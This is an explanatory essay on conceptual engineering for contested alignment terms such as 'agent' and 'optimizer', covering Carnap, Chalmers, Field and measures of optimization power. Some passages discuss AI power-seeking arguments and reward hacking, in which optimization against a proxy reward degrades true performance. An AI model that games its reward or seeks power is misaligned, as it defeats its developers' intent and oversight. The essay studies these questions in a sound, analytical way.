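# Satisficing, optimization and agency: contested terms in AI alignment and how to revise them

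## What are researchers disagreeing about when they disagree about a word?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what people want them to. The name dates from the mid-2010s, when the people using it had highly advanced future systems in mind. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes how it has since spread to the everyday training of chatbots and image models. Researchers in the field use several recurring terms in incompatible senses, among them "agent", "optimizer", "goal-directed", "satisficing" and "mild optimization". These terms are candidates for conceptual engineering, the part of philosophy that assesses concepts and proposes how to improve, split, replace or retire them.

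These terms are candidates for revision because conclusions depend on them. For example, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out and criticizes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI may seek power over humanity. The argument's first premise is that it will become feasible to build "relevantly powerful and agentic" AI systems. Later premises hold that people will have strong incentives to build them, that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power on a scale that ends in catastrophe. The argument covers only systems that count as "agentic", so if two people apply that word differently, one could accept the argument and the other reject it even though they expect the same behaviour from every system.

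### Utility, maximizers and policies

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, supplies much of the vocabulary from which researchers build their definitions. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how much somebody prefers it to the alternatives. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

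Here $A$ is the option, $o$ runs over the outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of $o$ if the agent chooses $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has utility 5. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered if it doesn't (utility 10). Leaving the umbrella has expected utility 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice, with expected utility 5.

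The size of the utilities matters as well as their order. If the three utilities change from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8, the walker still likes being wet least and being unburdened most, but getting wet is now only a little worse than carrying the umbrella. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it.

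A maximizer is an agent that always takes an option with the highest expected utility. The definition specifies which options the agent takes, but not how it arrives at them. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives conditions under which an agent's preferences fit this definition. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it for preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. Suppose that an agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences never run in a circle, that tiny changes in probability never reverse them abruptly, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion never changes which of them it prefers. Then there is some utility function on which the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility. An animal or a program could meet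 these conditions without computing an average. One researcher might call it a maximizer because it meets them, while another might reserve the word for systems that calculate expected utility.

Not everyone treats "maximizer" as another word for "rational agent". The prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends says to maximize expected utility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists four standing challenges to it, including aversion to risk and goods that may not be comparable.

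A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Levine writes it $\pi(a \mid h)$, where $a$ is an action and $h$ is the history of everything the agent has seen and done. With the walker's original utilities and a chance of rain $p$, leaving the umbrella has expected utility $10(1-p)$, which is higher than the 5 from taking it whenever $p$ is below 0.5. A maximizing policy therefore takes the umbrella with probability 1 above that threshold and probability 0 below it, and may do anything at exactly 0.5. Tossing a coin every morning is also a policy, but it has lower expected utility than a maximizing policy unless $p$ is exactly 0.5.

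### Goodhart's law

Utility is hard to observe from outside. Suppose an employer wants the walker to be well off and, lacking a better measure, pays for each dry arrival. The utilities are still 0, 5 and 10, and the chance of rain is 90% on one morning and 5% on another.

| Policy | Expected dry arrivals | Total expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never carry the umbrella | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| Carry it on the 90% morning only | 1.95 | 14.5 |
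| Always carry it | 2.00 | 10.0 |

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy measure to stop tracking its target when somebody optimizes it hard. Here the proxy is dry arrivals. The first increase in dry arrivals makes the walker better off, but the last, a gain of a twentieth of a dry arrival, leaves the walker worse off than with no umbrella.

Developers cannwrite down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it on a proxy reward built from human ratings, AI-generated labels or automatic checks. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but later the score mostly reflects superficial features that correlate with quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in 2023 by optimizing harder and harder against a reward model, a network that predicts human judgements. The proxy score kept rising while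 performance on the "true" measure peaked and then fell. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this "true" measure was itself a second, fixed reward model standing in for human raters. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence about how soon it degrades performance in a deployed system.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of Goodhart's law. In the weak version, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks to zero among the highest-scoring options, so further optimization is useless. In the strong version, the correlation turns negative and further optimization does harm, as it did to the walker. Which version applies depends on how heavy the tail of the proxy's error is, meaning how often the proxy is wildly wrong compared with how often the goal takes extreme values. Arguing from Goodhart's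 law that optimization is dangerous therefore requires evidence for the strong version.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, facts and definitions

When two researchers disagree about whether some system is an agent or an optimizer, the trouble may lie in any of several places.

The word may be ambiguous, meaning it has more than one sense. "Bat" is the textbook case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011). Linguists call a word polysemous when its senses are related, and LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that "agent" and "alignment" are polysemous, each combining a narrow technical sense with a richer everyday one. Ambiguity causes problems through equivocation, an error in which an argument needs one word to have different senses in different steps, as in "Bats are mammals, there is a bat in the sports bag, so there is a mammal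 in the sports bag." A word can be broad without being ambiguous. "Uncle" covers a mother's brother and a father's brother under one meaning, and a word that applies to very different machines could be broad in the same way.

A vague word has borderline cases, even if it has only one sense. "Bald", for example, is vague but, as far as anyone can tell, unambiguous. Levine describes agency as coming in degrees, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature, through a chess engine that plans many moves towards checkmate, to a person who chooses goals and pursues them for decades. If that is the difficulty with "agent", listing separate senses will not help much, but a scale or a stipulated cut-off might. A word can also be both ambiguous and vague, with borderline cases for each of its senses.

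Some disagreements are about facts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that certain means, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad argues that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people and the law, and so would not necessarily rob a bank given the chance. Whether future AI systems will have similar scruples is a factual question that a definition of "agent" cannot settle. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) fixes the terms in advance by assuming that agents maximize expected utility, but still has to work out what follows. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may predict little, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by how much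 power they offer unless we already know its goals.

That dispute, too, is only partly factual. Thorstad notes that many arguments of this kind assume that AI systems have goals and optimize them, roughly as a maximizer would, and that this "may not be obvious". Jha and colleagues find a similar mixture in disputes over the word "alignment". They argue that these disputes are not merely about values. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they observe, so researchers who give the topic low priority must find a takeover implausible. The inference is a little hasty, since one can think a takeover possible and still judge present harms more urgent. But they are surely right that the disagreement is partly about what will happen.

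Researchers can agree on the facts and understand each other's usage but still disagree about which definition the field should adopt. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposes minimum requirements that exclude basic chatbots. Bent gives two practical reasons: benchmarks built on different assumptions are hard to compare, and policymakers may copy a definition that researchers have already abandoned. Someone could know everything Bent knows about chatbots and still prefer a broader definition. The case for or against such a proposal rests on its usefulness and drawbacks.

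### The man and the squirrel

The standard illustration of a verbal dispute comes from William James, in *What Pragmatism Means* (1907). James returned from a walk to find a camping party arguing about a puzzle. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and a man on the far side runs round the tree to see it. The squirrel moves just as fast, always keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but the campers were evenly split on whether he goes round the squirrel.

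James answered that it depends on what the party meant by "going round". The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north of it, then east, south, west and north again. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its right side, behind it, at its left and in front again, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him throughout. Nobody had a false belief about where the man or the squirrel was.

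Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, generalizes the case. A dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises *wholly* from that disagreement. Many disputes are only partly verbal, so they don't meet this definition. Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is arguing. If two people agree that the man circled an animal but one of them thinks it was a mouse, they can dispute the same sentence because they disagree about which animal it was. So "Are language models agents?" may be a verbal question between one pair of researchers and a factual one between another.

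One or two of James's campers called the answer an evasion and said they had meant plain English "round". Chalmers has a variant of the story that meets this complaint. In it, both parties mean whatever their linguistic community means by "go round", and the community has a single meaning, so one party is wrong about English. The argument is still as pointless as before, because settling the usage would end it without teaching either side anything about squirrels. Likewise, a researcher who insists on using "agent" in its ordinary sense does not turn a dispute about the word into one about AI systems.

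Disputes over a word can still matter when its definition affects how people are treated, as with "marriage" and "torture", two of Chalmers's examples. The definition of "AI agents" would matter in a similar way if a statute regulated them. When nothing like this depends on the word, the parties do better to set it aside. Philosophers have methods for doing so, such as restating the dispute without the contested word.

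### Words, concepts and measurements

A word is a piece of language, while a concept is a way of sorting things, and one word can express several concepts, as "bat" does. An operational definition is a third thing, which defines something by the procedure used to measure it.

The physicist P. W. Bridgman wanted to merge the last two. He wrote in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than a set of operations (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). People measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, so on this view they are using two concepts of length, which strictly should have two names. Bridgman allowed a shared name for convenience, as long as the procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used. Philosophers now mostly regard the doctrine as extreme, but his condition for sharing a name is sensible, and AI researchers often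 don't check whether it is met.

Evaluators measure an AI system's time horizon by rating tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then finding the length at which the system succeeds about half the time. Levine reports that the time horizon on a suite of software tasks reached about sixteen hours in May 2026, having doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and faster recently. Levine uses this measure as a stand-in for agency, but points out that it involves no account of what a goal or a belief is. The measurement can therefore be accurate and still leave open whether the system has goals. Jha and colleagues recommend a similar distinction for "alignment", with researchers giving the stand-in they measure its own name, such as "preference alignment", to keep it separate from the ideal it is meant to serve.

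### "This chatbot is an agent"

Whether a chatbot that answers a question and remembers nothing afterwards is an agent depends on the definition. Bent cites a textbook tradition in which an agent takes input from its environment and produces actions that affect it. On a generous reading, the chatbot qualifies, because the question is an input and the answer affects whoever reads it. Tarsney uses the word, very roughly, for systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense, though it may become one if somebody embeds the same language model in software that makes plans and carries them out.

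The sentence can be used in an argument: agents tend to seek power; this chatbot is an agent; therefore this chatbot tends to seek power. The first premise is somewhat plausible only for systems with goals, and the second is true only in the textbook sense of "agent", so the argument equivocates, as the one about the bat did.

Calling a system "non-agentic" can also give false reassurance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", trained to explain events and estimate their probabilities instead of pursuing a goal, which could serve as a non-agentic guardrail on more dangerous systems. The proposal reserves "agentic" for systems trained to pursue goals, so a critic who calls the Scientist AI an agent because its answers change what people do is using the word in a different sense. That critic could drop the word and object that a system's answers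 could steer its operators into disaster whether or not it has goals, and calling the system non-agentic would not answer this objection. Another critic might suspect that training for good explanations would produce goals anyway, and changing the vocabulary would not resolve that factual question.

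## How do philosophers repair, divide or retire a concept?

The critic of the Scientist AI could give up the disputed word "agent", but there are other ways to handle a troublesome concept. Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett (2020), in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics*, list four options for dealing with a defective concept: live with the defect, improve the concept, replace it for certain purposes, or abandon it. A concept may be defective because it leads people to reason badly, holds back a science, does political harm, or has an incoherent or incomplete meaning. Philosophers choosing among the options usually start from the work of Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), who wanted to rebuild humanity's concepts one at a time.

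### Explication: from "warm" to temperature

Carnap's method, explication, replaces an inexact concept with one that is more exact and more useful for building theories. The philosopher first explains informally which use of the old concept they have in mind, with examples of what it clearly does and doesn't cover. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, explicated "true" as in "true sentence", not as in "true friend". The philosopher then gives explicit rules for using the new concept.

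One of Carnap's examples is "warm". People start by sorting things into warm and not warm, go on to compare them ("warmer than"), and eventually assign numbers, as in "25 degrees centigrade". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, sets out his four criteria for a good replacement, each of which is a matter of degree:

- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters. Warmer baths do have higher temperatures. The match need not be perfect, though. A steel railing in winter feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, and physicists side with the thermometer.
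- Exactness: the new concept has explicit rules and fewer borderline cases. People can argue about whether a room is warm long after they agree that it is at 19 degrees.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept figures in many general laws. Temperature appears in the laws that govern gases, for example, and "warm" does not.
- Simplicity: the definition and the laws are simple. Carnap used this mainly to choose between candidates that did about equally well on the other three.

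A revised concept can differ from the old one even on clear cases. Whales were once clear examples of fish, and biologists found it useful to exclude them. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, notes that this example fits poorly with Carnap's insistence on exactness. The biologists' concept, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", could be just as vague as the everyday one and still be better, because it supports more generalizations. Brun therefore asks only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old. By the same reasoning, including a formula does not by itself make a definition good.

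Brun concludes that similarity is a matter of doing the old concept's job in the relevant contexts, so counting the cases that two concepts share doesn't measure it either. Ernst Zermelo defined the number two as the set $\{\{\varnothing\}\}$ and John von Neumann defined it as $\{\varnothing,\{\varnothing\}\}$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty set. These are different sets, so they can't both be what "two" meant all along, yet each does everything that arithmetic requires of the number two.

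Brun turns Carnap's advice into a four-step recipe and tries it on Friedrich Mohs's hardness scale for minerals. First, the mineralogist specifies that "harder" is to mean resistance to scratching, as opposed to bending or breaking, and that its purpose is to help people identify minerals. Second, the mineralogist sets conditions that any definition must meet. Diamond must come out harder than most minerals and talc as not hard at all, and if one mineral is harder than a second, and the second is harder than a third, the first must be harder than the third. Third, the mineralogist defines *x* as harder than *y* if *x* scratches *y* and leaves a visible mark. Fourth, the mineralogist checks this definition against the conditions. It does well, although some minerals resist scratching more on one face than on another. Mohs's definition is operational, but the conditions provide an independent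 standard for judging the scratch test.

### Splitting "confirmation" and "probability"

An explication can also produce two concepts from one word. Carnap found two in "confirmation", the relation between a hypothesis and the evidence that supports it. If $P(H)$ is the probability of a hypothesis and $P(H \mid E)$ is its probability given the evidence, then the evidence confirms the hypothesis *absolutely* when $P(H \mid E)$ is above some threshold, say 0.9, and *incrementally* when $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$. A medical test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.01 to 0.15 is a separating case, meaning an example that one sense of a word includes and another excludes. The result confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely, since 0.15 is far below the 0.9 threshold.

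Confusing these senses leads to serious errors. Carl Hempel showed in 1945 that a few plausible principles about confirmation imply that every statement confirms every other. Suppose someone tosses a fair penny and a fair dime, and the penny lands heads. This confirms "both coins landed heads", because it raises its probability from 1/4 to 1/2. That claim entails "the dime landed heads". So if evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever the claim entails, the penny's landing heads confirms that the dime did too, which is absurd.

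The argument uses "confirms" in two senses. The penny confirms "both coins landed heads" only incrementally, since it raises the probability to just 1/2, well short of 0.9. The principle about entailment holds only for absolute confirmation. A claim's consequences are always at least as probable as the claim, but evidence that raises the claim's probability need not raise the probability of its consequences. The two senses are easy to confuse, and Carnap admitted to doing so in parts of the first edition of his book on probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

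Carnap also divided "probability" into two senses, which he marked with subscripts. Probability₁ is the degree to which evidence supports a statement, and probability₂ is the long-run frequency with which something happens. Carnap thought it was futile for defenders of the logical and frequency conceptions to argue with each other, because their theories were about different things and science needed both concepts.

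### Field on Newton's "mass"

In "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference" (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field asked what Isaac Newton had referred to by "mass". Carnap's scientists could have noticed their ambiguity at any time, but nobody in Newton's day could have done the same, because the relevant distinction belonged to a theory that did not yet exist.

Einstein's special relativity provides two candidates. A body's rest mass $m_0$, which Field calls its proper mass, is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass grows with its speed $v$ relative to the observer:

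$$m_{\text{rel}} = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Newton's physics says that momentum is mass times velocity, and also that a body's mass is the same for all observers. According to relativity, momentum is $m_{\text{rel}}v$. So Newton's statement about momentum is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass, while his statement about observers is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass.

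This went unnoticed because rest mass and relativistic mass are nearly equal at everyday speeds. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, they differ by less than one part in a trillion. At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 1.25 times rest mass, so multiplying rest mass by velocity gives a momentum that is a fifth too low.

Newton's "mass" could be read as rest mass or relativistic mass, and Field argued that nothing in Newton's usage favours either reading. If Newton meant rest mass, he was right that mass is the same for all observers but wrong that momentum is mass times velocity. If he meant relativistic mass, the reverse is true. Field also denied that "mass" referred to nothing, because much of what Newton said with the word was true. For example, on either reading, it takes more force to give a body of greater mass the same acceleration between the same speeds.

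Field proposed that Newton's word "partially denoted" each quantity. On this view, a sentence of Newton's is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. The sentence about force is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "Mass is the same for all observers" are each neither true nor false. But if Newton had joined these two sentences with "and", the result would have been false, since each reading makes one half of it false. This verdict is strange, but it fits the case rather well, because each of Newton's claims was acceptable on some reading and no single reading made them all acceptable. It also means that a researcher can use an ambiguous word without being careless. One case from physics cannot settle the empirical question of whether splitting such words speeds up a science in general.

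### What is the concept for?

Carnap and Field were concerned with theories. The philosopher Sally Haslanger asks what people want a concept for, and the answer may be political. In a 2000 article on gender and race, she wanted concepts that would help people identify and fight injustice. She proposed counting someone as a woman, roughly, if society subordinates that person because of bodily features that people take as signs of a female's role in reproduction. A queen whom nobody subordinates would then not be a woman. This clearly does not match how English speakers use the word, but Haslanger was not trying to describe that use. Katharine Jenkins made a more telling criticism in 2016, objecting that the definition serves its own purpose badly because it leaves out some trans women, whom a feminist movement ought to include.

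A concept may also have conflicting purposes. In *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, Veit and Browning (2026) distinguish a naturalist kind from a moral kind and hold that the two often conflict. A revision that helps scientists explain behaviour might be a poor guide to whom we should blame for it.

Haslanger set out to improve concepts. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that people often revise concepts just to keep them working after a new technology has disrupted them. They call this adaptation. For example, by the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep some patients breathing indefinitely after an injury had ended all significant brain activity. Doctors and families did not know whether these patients were dead, or whether switching off the ventilator would count as killing them. The new concept of brain death, along with rules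 for treating brain-dead patients, resolved the uncertainty. Hopster and Löhr grant that the concept was an improvement on the confusion ventilators had caused, but doctors would have had no use for it before ventilators existed.

Brain death filled a gap, since people had no concept for the patients' condition. In other cases, more than one concept seems to fit, or an existing concept works against the aims of the people who use it. Hopster and Löhr's example of the second problem is "agency" as applied to large language models. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A group of AI ethicists objected that the institute's letter misattributed agency to artefacts, when accountability belongs to the people who build them. Adaptation here would mean defending the older, human-centred concept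 against a new use. The ethicists' objection is fair as a point about public debate but weaker as an argument about technical definitions, since one can call a system an agent and still hold its developer responsible.

### Barring the word

Before revising a concept, it helps to know how much of a dispute depends on the word. In Chalmers's test, the parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal. Roughly, a sentence is part of the original dispute if reasonable parties who agreed on whether it is true would then agree on the original question.

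Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find, once they stop using the word "planet", that they agree about Pluto's size, its orbit and everything else about it. They may still disagree about whether astronomers should define their terms to suit science or tradition. But that disagreement affects the original dispute only through the meaning of "planet", so Chalmers doesn't count it as a substantive part of the dispute.

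Philosophers disagree about whether people could have free will if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything they did. If two philosophers on opposite sides stop using the term "free will", they may find that they disagree about whether anybody in that world would be morally responsible. Another two may find that they agree on exactly how much responsibility people would have, and disagree only about whether it is enough for the term "free will" to apply.

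Chalmers has a special version of the test, the subscript gambit, for disputes of the form "What is X?" Suppose one side says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using the word "freedom", call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂, and look for disagreements in the new terms, perhaps over whether responsibility requires freedom₂.

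Subscripts also make it easier to spot cases that fit one sense of a term but not another. Some theorists of language call a property of an expression "semantic" if linguistic convention attaches it to the expression (semantic₁). Others call it "semantic" if it contributes to the conditions under which what a speaker says is true (semantic₂). The contrast between "and" and "but" is only semantic₁, and the identity of the person who says "I" is only semantic₂.

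The test fails when the language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral term in English, people who barred it could no longer state any moral disagreement, and they would wrongly conclude that their moral disputes had been verbal. Chalmers expects this problem only with especially basic concepts, and "satisficing" is surely not one of them.

When the test shows that a dispute is verbal, the parties may still have a good reason to continue it. Two people who know exactly where Buffalo is can argue over whether it is in the Midwest. One points out that the official census region excludes New York State, and the other doesn't care how the census draws its regions. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) call this a metalinguistic negotiation in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. Each speaker is tacitly promoting a way of using the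 word, though they appear to be arguing about the world. *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, a shorter summary by Sundell and Plunkett, suggests that many debates within philosophy are of this kind.

Plunkett and Sundell mainly argue that a disagreement doesn't show that both sides mean the same thing by a word, though philosophers often infer that it does. R. M. Hare, for example, imagined a missionary who calls meek people "good" among islanders who use the word to praise those who collect many scalps. Hare concluded that they must mean the same thing by "good" because they plainly disagree. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people can mean different things by a word and still disagree about how best to use it. Marques answers in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Hare's case seems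 to support Marques, because the missionary and the islanders would still disagree about whether to kill people even if they agreed to use separate words.

### Has the subject changed?

P. F. Strawson objected to explication in a 1963 volume on Carnap. He argued that to replace a concept is only "to change the subject", not to solve the philosophical problem the concept raised. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary language, and vanish when stated more exactly. Hempel's puzzle about confirmation supports Carnap, because nothing puzzling remains once the concept is split. But somebody who wonders whether fish feel pain is not obviously confused about a word, and a new definition of "pain" that fish trivially satisfy would not answer the question.

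Brun replies that the objection applies to some projects but not others. Botanists define "berry" so that bananas and aubergines are berries but strawberries are not. A cook could fairly complain that they have changed the subject, but the botanists have done nothing wrong, because their purpose does not require a concept that is useful in a kitchen. As a safeguard, Brun proposes specifying beforehand which uses the new concept must preserve for the purpose at hand. Where people want to understand the ordinary concept itself, as in Strawson's work, Brun concedes the objection and says that explication is not designed for that project.

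*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) strengthens Strawson's charge and then offers a reply. The stronger charge is that people who revise a concept may leave the original problem unsolved even if they stay on the subject. A sensible precaution is to return to the original question with the revised concept and ask whether the people who raised it would recognize an answer. Sometimes there is no older question to return to, as can happen when the concept is new. Chalmers argues in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020) for understanding conceptual engineering broadly, and on a broad view it includes building new concepts as well as revising old ones.

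### Can anyone control what a word means?

A word's meaning depends on how a whole community uses it, and often on experts whom most speakers never meet, so no individual can change it by decree. Herman Cappelen, in *Fixing Language* (2018), accepts that people have little control over how meanings change and barely understand it, but thinks they should try to improve their concepts anyway. *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* points out that people also often have an incentive to obstruct a revision. For example, a company that sells "AI agents" has little to gain from a definition that excludes its product.

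How much this matters depends on how many people have to change their habits. Two people in an argument can temporarily adopt subscripts without anyone's permission. Biologists who stopped counting whales as fish had to persuade other biologists, but fishmongers could keep using the word as before. Haslanger's proposal is far more demanding because a wide public has to adopt it. A research field that shares its vocabulary with journalists and advertisers has to persuade more people than the biologists did, but fewer than Haslanger does.

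*Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (*Inquiry*, 2026) rejects the engineering picture, in which someone takes a concept out of use, repairs it and returns it. It argues that concepts exist only through the continuing labour of the people who create, reproduce, contest and police them, in what it calls "conceptual economies". On this view, nobody can design a concept from outside such an economy, and implementation is not a separate stage at which people install a finished design.

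Defenders of revision can accept much of this. The article describes improving concepts as joining in the same work as everyone else, and does not conclude that it is futile. Carnap's method does not need a standpoint outside all practice either. Comparing an old concept with a proposed one requires a language other than the one that contains the proposal, and ordinary English will often do. The objection is stronger against anyone who publishes a definition and considers the matter closed, because somebody still has to teach the definition, use it in papers and object when colleagues slip back into the old usage.

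### A five-step procedure

These methods can be combined into one procedure by adding Chalmers's subscripts and a search for separating cases to Brun's recipe. "Mass" can serve as the example.

1. Collect uses. Gather the definitions, arguments and measurements in which people rely on the word. For "mass", these include Newton's statement about momentum and his assumption that a body's mass is the same for all observers.
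2. List senses. Give each one a subscript or a temporary name, and define it without the disputed word. The candidates here are $m_0$ and $m_{\text{rel}}$.
3. Find a separating case. A particle at 60% of the speed of light will do, since its $m_{\text{rel}}$ is a quarter larger than its $m_0$. If nobody can find such a case, the supposed senses may be one sense in different wording.
4. State the job each sense does. Rest mass characterizes a particle in the same way for every observer, and relativistic mass gives the particle's momentum when multiplied by its velocity.
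5. Decide whether to keep, split, replace or drop the word.

Keeping a word makes sense if it has only one sense, or if the context always makes clear which sense a speaker intends and no argument switches between senses. Splitting the concept is better when the senses differ in cases that matter and each is useful, as with absolute and incremental confirmation. People should replace a concept when it serves a useful purpose but another concept serves that purpose better, as temperature does for "warm" in physics. They can drop it when they can say everything they wanted to say without the word.

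Brun warns that there is no mechanical rule for balancing these considerations, and that people often have to return to an earlier step. Physicists did this with "mass". Relativistic mass is a body's total energy divided by $c^2$, and many physicists came to think the term was redundant because they already had "energy". They now mostly use "mass" to mean only rest mass.

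## Can optimization be recognized by its results?

The five-step procedure begins by collecting uses of a word, and "optimization" has many. According to *Defining optimization*, an entry in the research group Dovetail's wiki, there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, though people tend to feel they know one when they see it. One family of definitions looks only at where things end up, or would have ended up from other starting points, regardless of whether the system searches for answers internally. Such a definition would help anyone studying a neural network whose workings nobody can yet read.

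### Counting bits

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known measure of this kind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes and a default distribution $P_0$, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimization takes place. Suppose that outcome $x$ occurs. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high as $x$ and add up their default probabilities. The sum is the chance of doing at least this well by default. Optimization power is the negative logarithm of that chance, in base 2:

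$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} P_0(y)$$

where $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and the second best occurs, two of the eight are at least as good. The default chance is 2/8, or 1/4, which makes 2 bits. The best outcome earns 3 bits and the worst earns none. Each further bit halves the default chance, so a one-in-a-million result comes to about 20 bits.

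The sum covers all outcomes at least as good as $x$ because using the improbability of $x$ alone could give a bad outcome a high score. Any particular sequence of three coin tosses has probability 1/8, so three tails would score as high as three heads, even for someone who wants heads. With the sum, three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit because half of the eight sequences contain at least two heads.

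Luck can also produce bits, since picking at random among the eight outcomes yields about 1.1 bits on average. Partly for this reason, *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) puts more weight on the difference in bits between two states. Moving from the fifth-best outcome (0.68 bits) to the second best (2 bits) is 1.32 bits of "relative optimization". For Altair, optimization occurs when a system's state moves up an ordering over time, and the bits measure how far it has moved.

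The bits measure how hard a result would be to reach by chance. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that they don't measure how good the result is, since a plan could be ten thousand bits harder to find than a human one and only slightly better. A reader of the post added that the bits don't measure how difficult the problem is either. Subtracting one number from another is easy, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true. Solutions to the two problems get the same number of bits if a random guess is equally likely to solve either.

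For Yudkowsky, a system needs more than a high score to count as an optimizer. Treating it as one must also improve predictions, and there must be no better description that makes doing so unnecessary. For example, thirty heads in a row score 30 bits, but if the coin always lands heads, knowing that is enough to predict the result without treating the coin as an optimizer.

### What if some outcomes are much better than others?

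A ranking omits how much better one outcome is than another. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 9 and 10, an action that guarantees the middle one scores 0.58 bits. An action that yields the best or the worst with equal probability scores 0.79 bits on average, although its expected utility is 5 instead of 9. Rankings also make it hard to assess a system over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that one cannot average ranks over a history, only take something like the median or the worst.

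Using utilities creates a different problem, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fixes an agent's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. In the umbrella example, carrying the umbrella raises expected utility from 4 to 5, a gain of 25%. If we add 100 to every utility, the gain is from 104 to 105, less than 1%. A percentage gain therefore cannot measure optimization, and neither can anything else that depends on the choice of zero or unit.

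*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tries to get round this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome, $U_{\min}$. The candidate measure takes the share of the default surplus over the worst outcome that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one:

$$-\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \succeq x} P_0(y)\,[U(y)-U_{\min}]}{\sum_{y} P_0(y)\,[U(y)-U_{\min}]}$$

Rescaling the utilities does not change this ratio, but adding a bad outcome that has no chance of happening can. With utilities of 0, 9 and 10, the best outcome supplies 10/19 of the surplus and so earns 0.93 bits. If we add a fourth outcome with utility −1000 and no chance of happening, the surpluses of the original three become 1000, 1009 and 1010. The best outcome's share then falls to 1010/3019, and its score rises by 70% to 1.58 bits.

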